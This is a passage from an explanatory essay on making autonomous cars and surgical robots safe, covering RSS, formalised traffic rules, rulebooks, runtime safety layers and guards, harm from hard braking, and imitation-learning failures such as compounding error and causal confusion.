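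RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The car sets off at a safe distance, and each dangerous period ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill, so the next period also starts from a safe state. A car can run the calculation separately for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest result. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to accelerate and brake at once.

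After a crash, investigators can apply the same definitions to the recorded speeds and distances. If the gap became unsafe and the rear car waited two seconds before braking when the rule allowed one, the rear car is responsible. If the rear car responded correctly and the front car braked harder than B, the rear car followed the rule and the crash falls outside the guarantee. This test is much clearer than asking whether a network's behaviour was reasonable, but it reflects Mobileye's idea of responsibility, which no court has to adopt. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff note in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no basis in any national law. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a social judgement that combines an obligation to avoid aggressive driving with permission to drive assertively, and the line between the two varies between societies.

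RSS does not depend on how a car chooses its actions, so engineers can hold a learned planner to it as easily as a hand-written one.

### Temporal logic and the stop sign

Many traffic rules concern the order in which things happen and how long they last. Temporal logic can express such rules because it adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every moment from now on", and O means "at some earlier moment". In metric temporal logic, an operator can also carry a time limit. Maierhofer and colleagues write the German stop-sign rule in this form (simplified here):

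G( crossing the stop line ∧ stop sign ∧ no working traffic light ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s]( line just ahead ∧ standing still ) ) )

The formula requires that whenever the car crosses the line at a stop sign, and no traffic light controls the junction, it must already have stood still behind the line for three seconds. "Just ahead" means within 1 metre, and "standing still" means moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second. The researchers chose all three numbers. A program can check the formula against any recorded or planned drive. A car fails if it waits only two seconds or stops with its bumper over the line. The same notation would suit surgery, where a rule might be that the robot must clip a vessel before cutting it.

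Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of two German junctions against their rules. About 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, and most of the others rolled through slowly. But the 90% includes vehicles that never met a stop sign, because the formula is an "if … then" statement and they satisfy it automatically. Most of the recorded vehicles were in this group, so among drivers who did face the sign, the share who broke the rule must have been well above 10%.

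### Rulebooks and the stopped van

A formula that is only true or false gives no guidance when a car cannot obey every rule at once. Some temporal logics can also measure how far a car is from breaking a rule, as *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out, but that measure doesn't determine which rule the car should break. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the time the car spends above it. For a collision with a person, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can no longer avoid the collision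 will at least slow down as much as it can.

A rulebook ranks these rules. To choose between two paths, the car compares their scores on the highest rule, and a lower rule matters only if the paths tie on the higher ones. Engineers can leave some pairs of rules unranked until they have a reason to rank them. They can also write one rulebook for general use and add local rules for each country.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from the next. Adapted to this scene, an example from Censi and colleagues has four paths:

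| Path | Blocked by van | Crosses line | Too close to van | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| C: cross the line and leave room | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer still |
| D: cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Avoiding blockage is the highest rule and path length the lowest. If staying in the lane ranks above leaving room, the car chooses B. With those two reversed, it chooses C over D, which has the same scores but is longer. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in the planner of their Renault Zoe test car, with a stationary vehicle ahead, and the planned path changed with the ranking.

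If a car is also oncoming, and a rule against collisions is added at the top of the ranking, C and D are no longer acceptable. Under the ranking that puts leaving room above staying in the lane, the car now chooses B, because A leaves it blocked and avoiding blockage still ranks above leaving room. It squeezes past the van when it should wait. An engineer can fix this by having the planner also consider a fifth path, on which the car waits for the oncoming car to pass and then crosses the line. The example supports writing the rules down, because an engineer can find the mistake on paper before any car has driven.

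### Formalising the German traffic code

RSS and rulebooks let engineers choose their own rules, but a car on a public road must also obey existing law. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues observe in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that lawmakers seldom write traffic rules in the detail an engineer would expect. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) found how much detail was missing when they translated the German rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They split each rule into a condition and a requirement, looked for exceptions, and added "unless" clauses to the condition.

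Germany's traffic code does not define "overtaking". German courts have ruled that passing another vehicle is enough, even without a lane change, so a driver can illegally overtake on the right while staying in lane. Drivers may overtake only at a speed "substantially higher" than that of the other vehicle. A court had interpreted this as a difference of 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had nothing better. The ban on passing on the right has six exceptions, two of which apply in dense traffic, but the law sets no threshold for density. Where a lane ends, the code requires drivers in the next lane to let merging drivers in one at a time. It also gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, without making either rule an exception to the other. Esterle and colleagues concluded that the two rules contradict each other and that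 lawmakers should clarify them.

A second German team, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, worked through many of the same provisions in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* and sometimes reached different answers. They drew on court rulings and lawyers' advice as well as the code. If a column of cars in the left lane is moving at 50 km/h with 30 metres between them, Maierhofer and colleagues define it as a queue, because at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are doing no more than 60 km/h. A car on the right may therefore pass at a slightly higher speed. The same manoeuvre is illegal under the definition Esterle and colleagues used in their tests, which counts traffic as dense only if eight or more vehicles are within 20 metres.

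Depending on such choices, two precise versions of the duty to be able to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly can require very different gaps. The interstate study assumes that the automated car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, almost as hard as the vehicle in front, which brakes at 10.5. At 20 metres per second, its formula gives a gap of about 7 metres, while the RSS example above gave 56.5 metres at the same speed.

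When Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, only about 37% obeyed all the rules tested. About 63% kept a safe distance throughout, and 78% kept to the speed limit. Some of the violations may reflect a stricter reading of the law than the police enforce, but speeding is not a matter of interpretation. The result weakens the claim that copying people gives a car good values, but it also means that a car that follows every rule will behave unlike most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect that cars with fast reactions can obey the rules without holding anyone up.

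### Objections and replies

Elluswamy is right that rules conflict, as the zip-merging case confirms. Defenders of written rules usually reply that engineers can find these conflicts in advance. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling each traffic rule as a small machine with states and clocks, then running the machines side by side to find conflicts. A network trained on human driving resolves the same conflicts, but no one knows how it does so.

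Ranking the rules then resolves the conflicts, but under a strict ranking the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs the largest violation of a lower one. On Elluswamy's wet road, a rulebook that puts "stay out of the oncoming lane" above "avoid puddles" will send the car through the water even if the road is empty for a kilometre. Engineers can soften this by scoring the risk of a collision in the oncoming lane instead of the car's presence there, which brings the score close to zero on an open road. They can also give two rules equal rank and combine their scores with weights, as Censi and colleagues allow, but then they have to choose the weights, which Tesla gave up on doing. Someone also has to decide the order of the rules. Censi and colleagues regard every priority below human safety as open to debate, and want the public to settle the important ones through regulation.

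Words like "reasonable" are harder to specify, because lawmakers often choose them on purpose. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used a language model to translate traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The model turned the requirement to keep a safe distance into a condition named "safe_distance" with no number attached. This matched the law, but a car cannot apply it without a number. Advocates of written rules answer that every car acts on some number anyway. If a network follows other cars at 30 metres, then 30 metres is in effect its reasonable distance, but nobody has had the chance to object. Maierhofer and colleagues add that the law is vague partly because courts must often judge with little evidence, whereas automated cars record the whole scene. These are good reasons to publish the number, but they do not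 show that one number will suit every situation a judge might have had in mind.

Exceptions are the most practical difficulty. The 20 rules that Zin and colleagues used all come from German court decisions about the solid white line. A driver may cross it where it marks the edge of the carriageway, and otherwise "only in exceptional cases", which do not include passing a car that is waiting to turn left, reaching a driveway, or identifying an offender whose offence did no harm. None of the 20 rules covers a stopped van, so the decision to cross the line reflected the view of the rulebook's engineers about what is sensible, and a German court might disagree.

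Even this small part of the law is more than nuTonomy's cars had to handle. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production system had about 15 rules, and estimated that covering all the traffic law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Language models may make it easier to translate the law into rules. The best method tested by Zin and colleagues translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have surpassed. Lawyers can check a translation before any car uses it, so a 25% error rate is less alarming than it would be on the road. But the model did not consistently identify which rule prevails when two conflict, and a longer list of rules makes that problem worse.

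Finally, a car can apply a rule only to what it has perceived. The RSS formula uses the speed of the car in front. If that car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the sensors report 20, the computed gap of 56.5 metres is about 11 metres too short, and the proof no longer applies. The junction rules assume a clear view and don't cover pedestrians, cyclists or signals from police officers. A no-go zone around an artery has the same weakness, since the robot must know where the artery is after the tissue has moved.

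Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that separating perception from planning makes such errors easier to manage. Engineers can test perception on labelled recordings, because what a car detects depends little on what it does next, and they can require at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. How much this redundancy helps depends on whether the two systems fail independently in practice. Better testing will not solve another problem, which is that a rule about pedestrians or vehicles applies only once the system has classified an object as one or the other, while a network can learn to slow down for objects it has no category for. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz partly accept this, and suggest adding a subsystem that bypasses the readable model of the scene.

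## The case for a learned system inside explicit limits

Engineers can apply RSS to any trajectory, so they can use it, or other written limits, to check a learned driver. The main argument for this combined design is that checking a path is easier than choosing one. Nobody has managed to write down the judgement needed to choose a good path through a busy junction, but a few lines of code can test whether a given path crosses the stop line on red.

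Waymo is the most prominent company to defend this position. It has a commercial stake in it, because it competes with Tesla and Wayve for robotaxi passengers.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post, describes a jointly trained model that also produces readable outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these outputs to check the car's plans as it drives, to build simulations and to score driving during reinforcement learning. The networks in the car are smaller copies of models too large to run there in real time. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories these smaller networks generate.

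The readable outputs matter because a program can't test whether a path hits a cyclist without the cyclist's position. If a network outputs only steering commands, its safety layer has to locate the cyclist using its own sensing.

In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued for this design over pure end-to-end driving. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, he writes that a network that maps pixels straight to steering can fail in ways that are hard to explain, and calls the validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports his further argument that even the largest models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot retry after a bad answer. He also says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at its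 scale of operation. He gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the systems fell. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start, and does not consider the debate settled.

Waymo describes its validation layer as "AI-based", with techniques such as reinforcement learning, but also says it enforces "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and works as a backstop when a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Both descriptions can be true if people wrote the limits and a network supplies the measurements. Suppose the layer rejects every path with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of touching a pedestrian. Code can apply that threshold without exception, but if a network estimates the chance at 1 in 20,000 when it is really 1 in 200, the layer lets the path through. If the layer works this way, Waymo's own objection to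 black boxes would also apply to the network inside it.

Waymo has not explained which parts of the layer are written and which are learned. Neither post reports how often the layer intervenes, how often it does so wrongly, how many dangerous paths it misses, or what the car does after a rejection. The layer may also depend partly on the system it checks, since Waymo says the model that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation".

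Other published safeguards do not fill these gaps. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two onboard computers that normally share the work and can each take over if the other develops a fault. Like Tesla's paired computers, they offer little protection against a bad driving decision. Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo's Backup Systems* mentions independent collision avoidance systems that constantly scan the road, but Waymo's two posts do not identify the validation layer as one of them. Waymo (2025) also reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited how it manages its safety case, but an audit of that process does not measure the layer's error rate.

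Waymo's crash record cannot settle the matter either, because it reflects the whole system, including the sensors, maps and remote staff. One design's record may also be weak evidence about the next design's safety. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle" and that any claim that its predecessor's safety data still applied would be suspect.

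### General Motors and compound AI

General Motors' *Compound AI* (2026), a March post by its director of onboard autonomy, Pratik Agarwal, argues that putting guardrails around a finished end-to-end network makes it safer but is not enough, because engineers still struggle to understand and validate the network, and it still needs as much training data. General Motors therefore also puts structure inside the learned system. Mobileye also calls its own design "compound AI".

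In General Motors' version, shared encoders turn the sensor data into learned vectors, and perception decoders turn those vectors into a readable map and tracks of moving objects. The trajectory generator receives the vectors, the map and the tracks. Guardrails then check its trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. During training, engineers also use the map and tracks to reward progress and penalise collisions.

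If a car built this way cuts off a cyclist, an engineer can check the tracks. If the cyclist is missing, that suggests a fault in perception. If the cyclist was tracked correctly, it suggests a fault in the planner or the guardrails. But the guardrails can read the same tracks as the planner, so both may miss a cyclist who isn't in them. General Motors also plans to derive its whole range, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from this one system. An improvement would therefore reach every product, but an undiscovered fault could too. Agarwal reports no test results.

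### How a layer changes an unsafe command

When a check rejects the learned policy's command, the machine still needs a safe one. The standard methods are to hand control to a trusted fallback, remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, or compute the nearest safe action. A surgical example shows how they differ. The tip of an instrument is 5 mm from a blood vessel and must stay at least 2 mm away. The learned policy commands it to move straight towards the vessel at 6 mm per second.

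The Simplex architecture combines a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, such as a learned one, with a simple controller that engineers have verified and a switch between them. The switch must act before a limit is broken, while the simple controller can still prevent it. Suppose a surgical robot must keep its tool tip at least 2 mm from a vessel. The simple controller stops the tip within 0.5 mm, and the switch checks the distance ten times a second. If the tip approaches at 6 mm per second, it moves 0.6 mm between checks, so its distance from the vessel falls from 5 mm to 4.4, 3.8, 3.2 and 2.6. By the next check it would be 2.0 mm away, and stopping from there could bring it to 1.5 mm. The switch therefore hands over at 2.6 mm, and the tip stops at least 2.1 mm from the vessel. Engineers can use Simplex without understanding the learned controller, as long as they know the states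 from which the simple controller works.

Shielding removes unsafe actions. Suppose the policy can hold still, advance 1 mm or advance 4 mm. The shield deletes the last option, which would leave the tip 1 mm from the vessel, and lets the policy choose between the other two. A shield also has to look more than one move ahead. A car 30 metres from a wall at 30 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. To find such states, engineers mark every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which all moves could lead to a marked one, and repeat this second step until they find no more. The shield then deletes any move that could lead into a marked state. The method is exact when there are few enough states and moves to list. Positions and speeds on a road vary continuously, so engineers have to approximate.

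A control barrier function finds the nearest safe action. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. Here h is the distance to the vessel minus the 2 mm margin, so it starts at 3 mm. They then limit how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

When the tip moves towards the vessel at speed v, h shrinks at rate v. With k set at 1 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ h, and the highest permitted approach speed is 3 mm per second. A small optimisation finds the permitted command closest to the policy's command, so the layer cuts the commanded 6 mm per second to 3. The cap falls as the tip gets closer. If the policy keeps commanding 6 mm per second, h is about 1.1 mm after one second and 0.15 mm after three, and in the mathematical model it never reaches zero. The layer does not restrict movement away from the vessel.

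The calculation depends on knowing where the tip and the vessel are. If the measured distance could be wrong by 1 mm, the vessel may be only 4 mm away. The engineer should then use h = 4 − 2 = 2 mm, and the cap becomes 2 mm per second. With an error of 3 mm, the cap is zero and the instrument cannot move any closer.

Tissue also moves. Suppose breathing pushes the vessel towards the tip at 2.5 mm per second, with the 1 mm error still included. The condition is now v + 2.5 ≤ 2, so the tip must retreat at 0.5 mm per second or more. If the instrument is holding tissue and cannot retreat, no command meets the condition.

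### A guard for a driving network

In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues tested a nearest-safe-action layer in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. They added it, without retraining, to TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a network that learned to drive by imitation from camera, lidar and radar data. TFv6 outputs a steering command and a number u between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). Five written rules limit these two numbers, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed. Each rule limits only one of the numbers, so the layer finds the nearest safe command by cutting each number back to its strictest limit.

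Most of the rules work out the highest speed from which the car could still stop, and compare it with the car's speed v:

safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

limit on u = (safe speed − v) / scaling speed

Suppose a car is 20 metres from the stop line at a red light, and assume, for illustration, a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared and a scaling speed of 5 metres per second. The safe speed is then 12.65 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 14 metres per second, the limit is −0.27, and the guard turns any request for throttle into light braking. An engineer can trace that braking to the red-light rule and the numbers in it.

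The obstacle rule is more complicated. The guard checks only for obstacles close to the network's planned path, because a fixed-size early-warning box in front of the car would make it brake for parked cars on a bend. It requires a stopping distance based on RSS. If the path swerves, the guard treats this as driving around the obstacle and narrows the zone it checks. That avoids blocking a sensible manoeuvre, but it makes the check depend on the network's plan at a critical moment.

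The researchers used Fail2Drive, a set of 200 short simulated routes with rare hazards, grouped into 100 pairs. One route in each pair presents a hazard with familiar objects. The other keeps the same road and driving task but changes the objects' appearance and arrangement. The success rate is the share of routes completed cleanly, while the driving score gives partial credit for progress and deducts points for infractions.

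| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 93.3 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard reduced collisions most in the situations where the network's training had helped least. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. With three runs on each of 100 routes, the pedestrian figures correspond to about 19 collisions without the guard and 9 with it, so the reduction is more certain than its exact size. In one scene, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it. The guard stopped the car because its radar check responds to any solid object, including those the network doesn't recognize.

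The guard also slowed the car. The share of routes on which it drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark with scenarios that the network already handled well, the guard reduced the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reply that a benchmark should not treat a cautious stop and a collision as similar failures. They are right, but a simulator that records a stalled car as a timeout leaves out some of the risk of stopping in traffic.

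The study is good evidence that a few written rules can catch mistakes that a strong learned driver still makes. It is weaker evidence that the guard would work on any end-to-end system, because the researchers tried only one network. The scores without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard instead of the researchers' own runs, so differences in set-up could explain some of the smaller gaps.

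A guard that can only restrict commands does not add a plan, and two other entries on the leaderboard suggest that even perfect perception is not enough without good planning. A rule-based planner that reads the true state of the simulated world completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes. PlanT 2.0, which receives the same information but has a learned planner, completed only 58.0%.

### Handing over to a second planner

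*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback planner to a learned driving system. The design resembles Simplex, but its fallback is much more complicated than a verified emergency stop. An older network, TransFuser++, drives by default. A monitor predicts where the network's path will take the car and, at points along it, adds up the risk from other road users, lane markings, junctions and the edge of the road. If the highest total exceeds a threshold, a conventional planner takes over and searches for a less risky path.

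Written rules shape the risk values. For example, the car has the right of way at a junction by default. A red light overrides that rule, and so does an approaching ambulance. Once the car is inside the junction, a higher-priority rule overrides both so that the car does not stop there.

The researchers tested one kind of emergency, in which a car or an ambulance runs a red light. They varied the junction, the distance and the other vehicle's speed to produce 160 scenarios. TransFuser++ hit the other vehicle in 48 of them on its own, and in 5 with the monitor and second planner. But the intervention also caused 7 collisions with trees or fences, while TransFuser++ alone had none. In these cases the second planner planned a sharper turn away from the other vehicle than the car could follow, and the car left the road.

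TFv6 without a guard hit the other vehicle in 8 scenarios and hit nothing else. On this test, a better network did about as well as an older one with a safety system, and avoided the new collisions. This gives some support to Kendall's objection that hybrids often combine the disadvantages of both approaches. However, TFv6 did benefit from a guard on Fail2Drive. Better training can remove many of the failures a safety layer would catch, but the layer can still be useful, especially when the scene is unfamiliar.

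The comparison also favors the hybrid in some ways. The simulator gave the monitor the exact speeds of other vehicles and identified the ambulances, and the system ran slower than real time. A car on the road would have to estimate those speeds, recognize ambulances, and decide within a fraction of a second.

### Shared blind spots

A safety layer adds little when it makes the same mistake as the driving network. TFv6's safety layer gets its object detections, map and planned path from that network, so it can miss a pedestrian that the network misses.

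A safety layer can lose much of its benefit if it shares even a small weakness with the driving network. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and a separate detector misses 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the safety layer instead relies on the network's own detections, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of the network's misses come from conditions that also blind the detector, such as heavy spray, both miss the person about once in 92,000 encounters, roughly 11 times as often as with independent failures.

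Independent sensing is the best reply. The guard's radar check is a limited form of it, since it can stop the car for an object that the camera network has not recognised. It would not help with a red light, because radar cannot detect the light's colour, or with a pedestrian beside the road who is about to cross. The guard is also not fully independent, because it uses the network's planned path to decide which radar returns matter. In Waymo's cars, the main encoder fuses the camera, lidar and radar data, so one faulty interpretation could cause errors in everything that depends on it. A second system protects against that only if it processes some of the data separately.

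Engineers can also widen the margins when the system's uncertainty is high, as in the surgical example. This works when the system estimates its uncertainty accurately. If a robot's estimate of a vessel's position is off by 1 mm but the robot reports an error of at most 0.2 mm, it will leave too small a margin. If no sensor has detected an object, the system has no position to draw a margin around.

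### When no safe action is left

If TFv6 steers into the oncoming lane, every command the guard permits may keep the car there. In one Fail2Drive scene, the guard stopped the car and the run timed out. On a real road, an oncoming driver might not have been able to stop.

Defenders of the combined design reply that a well-made layer acts before the car reaches such a state. Simplex switches to the fallback while the fallback still works, and shielding blocks the moves that lead to a trap. In the mathematical version, the system always has an action that takes it from one safe state to another. That guarantee depends on assumptions about how others behave and how the machine responds, and the collisions with fences show what can happen when the assumption about the machine is wrong. Five separate limits on throttle, brake and steering don't provide this guarantee, as the oncoming-lane case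 shows.

A layer can also look for alternatives rather than only block the first plan. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) varies a network's preferred path slightly in direction, speed and position, adds the network's second and third choices, and selects the safest candidate. In a benchmark of 12,146 recorded scenes, the number in which the planned path collided, left the road or went the wrong way fell from 653 to 340. Some of that improvement came from extra safety penalties during training, but the results do not show how much. Other road users in the benchmark do not react to the car. The remaining 340 failures include any scenes in which every candidate was unsafe or the layer misjudged which one was safe.

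### Too much caution, and harm from braking

Every safety margin blocks some harmless actions. A 2 mm zone that keeps a surgical robot from accidentally touching a vessel also keeps it from deliberately clipping that vessel. A car that refuses every doubtful gap may never join a busy roundabout. Developers can reduce the problem by making the limit depend on detection confidence. For example, when the guard on TFv6 is uncertain about a red light, it restricts the car gradually instead of stopping it abruptly.

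Stopping can also injure people. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled the software in 258 vehicles because they could brake hard unexpectedly when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crossing, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025). Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that two rear-end collisions injured motorcyclists. Zoox had by then updated the software. Under RSS, the motorcyclists might well have been responsible for following too closely, but the braking was still harmful.

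People inside the cars are at risk too. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarises workplace injury data that TechCrunch examined. A company that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. At Zoox, some sudden stops came after the driving system shut down completely in response to an internal problem. Both companies point to the millions of miles they have driven in testing, and Zoox adds that hard braking is sometimes necessary.

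None of these reports attributes the braking to a separate safety layer, and a learned planner could have caused it. They are still relevant because many safety layers are designed to brake in uncertain situations, on the assumption that stopping is safe. That assumption is often reasonable at low speed on an empty street, but much less so on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Stopping can also be unsafe in surgery, for example when a robot freezes with a needle halfway through moving tissue.

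A safety layer can adjust how hard it brakes based on the traffic behind the car, or require stronger evidence before an emergency stop. With the same sensors, though, requiring stronger evidence will also delay braking for some real obstacles. If a second sensor can confirm or rule out the obstacle, engineers can reduce false alarms without causing as many late stops.

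## Can the goal be learned from demonstrations or rewards?

A safety layer blocks some actions, but the policy inside it still needs a goal. Developers can avoid writing that goal out as rules by training the policy on recordings of experts or by scoring its behaviour. However, recordings show what the experts did but not why, and a score covers only what its designers thought to count.

### How small errors compound

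A policy trained by imitation has seen only the situations that experts got into. One late turn can take it somewhere no expert recorded, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that in situations an expert would reach, the policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε at each step, and that the task lasts T steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the policy would make Tε of them on average. But one mistake can throw it off for the rest of the task, which may mean up to T further mistakes. The worst case is therefore

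expected mistakes = Tε × T = T²ε

Suppose a car chooses an action ten times a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong. On a one-minute drive, T is 600, so Tε is 0.006 and T²ε is 3.6. On a ten-minute drive, Tε rises tenfold to 0.06, while the worst case, T²ε, rises a hundredfold to 360.

According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), some tasks do behave this way. Many are milder, because an expert who took over after the mistake could recover within a few steps. If a mistake adds at most u to the total loss when an expert takes over afterwards, and the policy's error rate is still ε in the situations it gets itself into, the total loss is at most uTε. For a car that is ten centimetres off centre, u is small because the car can steer back, but for a surgical robot that has cut the wrong vessel, u may be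 as large as the number of steps left in the operation, because the cut cannot be undone.

To keep the error rate low in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let the policy act, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain on the full dataset and repeat. NVIDIA's shifted camera images served a similar purpose without the expert, but covered only deviations that the engineers had thought of. DAgger's drawback is that developers must let a half-trained policy make mistakes, so for cars they usually do this in simulation.

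Large driving models still have this problem. SimLingo, a recent model, had near-collisions far more often when it drove in a simulator than in its training data. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained SimLingo further on situations from its own driving, which cut the share of moments within 0.1 seconds of a collision by 45%. But *LaWanle* (2026) notes that most training of end-to-end driving models after imitation still uses recorded situations.

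*DriveMLP* (2026) describes a less labor-intensive form of closed-loop training, in which the policy drives in simulation and receives more reward the closer it stays to the expert's path. Nobody has to label new situations or define good driving. But the reward penalizes every departure from that path, including sensible alternatives that the expert didn't take.

### Copying the wrong cause

More recordings may not help if a policy has learned to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, such as for a pedestrian. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until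 the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to respond to the pedestrian instead, and drives well.

The example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games. They printed the player's previous action in a corner of the screen and trained one network with it and one without. In Pong, the network with the previous action on screen predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, where a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings better than one that did not, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The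 Pong result is cleaner, and it shows that a test on recordings cannot reveal the fault because the false cue works in every recording.

A car's own speed can also be a false cue. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the system records ten frames a second. A policy that has learned to stay stopped whenever the car is stopped chooses the right action in 299 of those 300 frames, but it never drives off.

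Several recent studies find shortcuts of this kind in large driving models. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), planners have achieved competitive results using only the car's own motion and route, with no information about the scene. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reduced this dependence by adding a network branch that must plan from the surroundings without data on the car's motion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the drop in performance when end-to-end models move from recordings to closed-loop tests to causal confusion. Compounding error would produce the same drop, so the drop alone is not enough to identify the cause.

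That study's own system succeeded on 48.6% of the Bench2Drive routes, then a leading result. TFv6, which also learned by imitation, has since succeeded on nearly all of them. This is good evidence that imitation can teach a policy what to do in familiar scenes, but weaker evidence that the policy has learned the right causes, because TFv6 did much worse on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes. *LaWanle* leaves out benchmarks built on CARLA, the simulator used in both tests, because a policy can overfit to the simulator's game-like images and few scripted scenes.

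De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the true causes of the expert's actions by experiment. They train one network that can work with any combination of its inputs switched off, then search for the combination that leaves only those causes. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, so the method estimates from a sample how much each input helps. It can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the combinations disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. If no expert is available, it lets policies with different combinations of inputs act and compares their scores. Someone then has to define the score, which learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid.

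*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews earlier cases of this kind in cars and robot arms and concludes that causal confusion remains a hazard. Each case has needed its own fix, except where developers could keep querying an expert. Some researchers attribute the failures to distribution shift and reject the idea of causal confusion altogether, but this dispute has not led to a less demanding general remedy.

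### Rolling stops, coded and learned

Even a policy that copied drivers for the right reasons would copy their illegal habits. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their driver-assistance software could take them through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), describes this as a designed function with its own name and a list of conditions, so the recall is not a clear example of copying. The car rolled through a stop only if the driver had enabled the function in the settings, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise it stopped completely.

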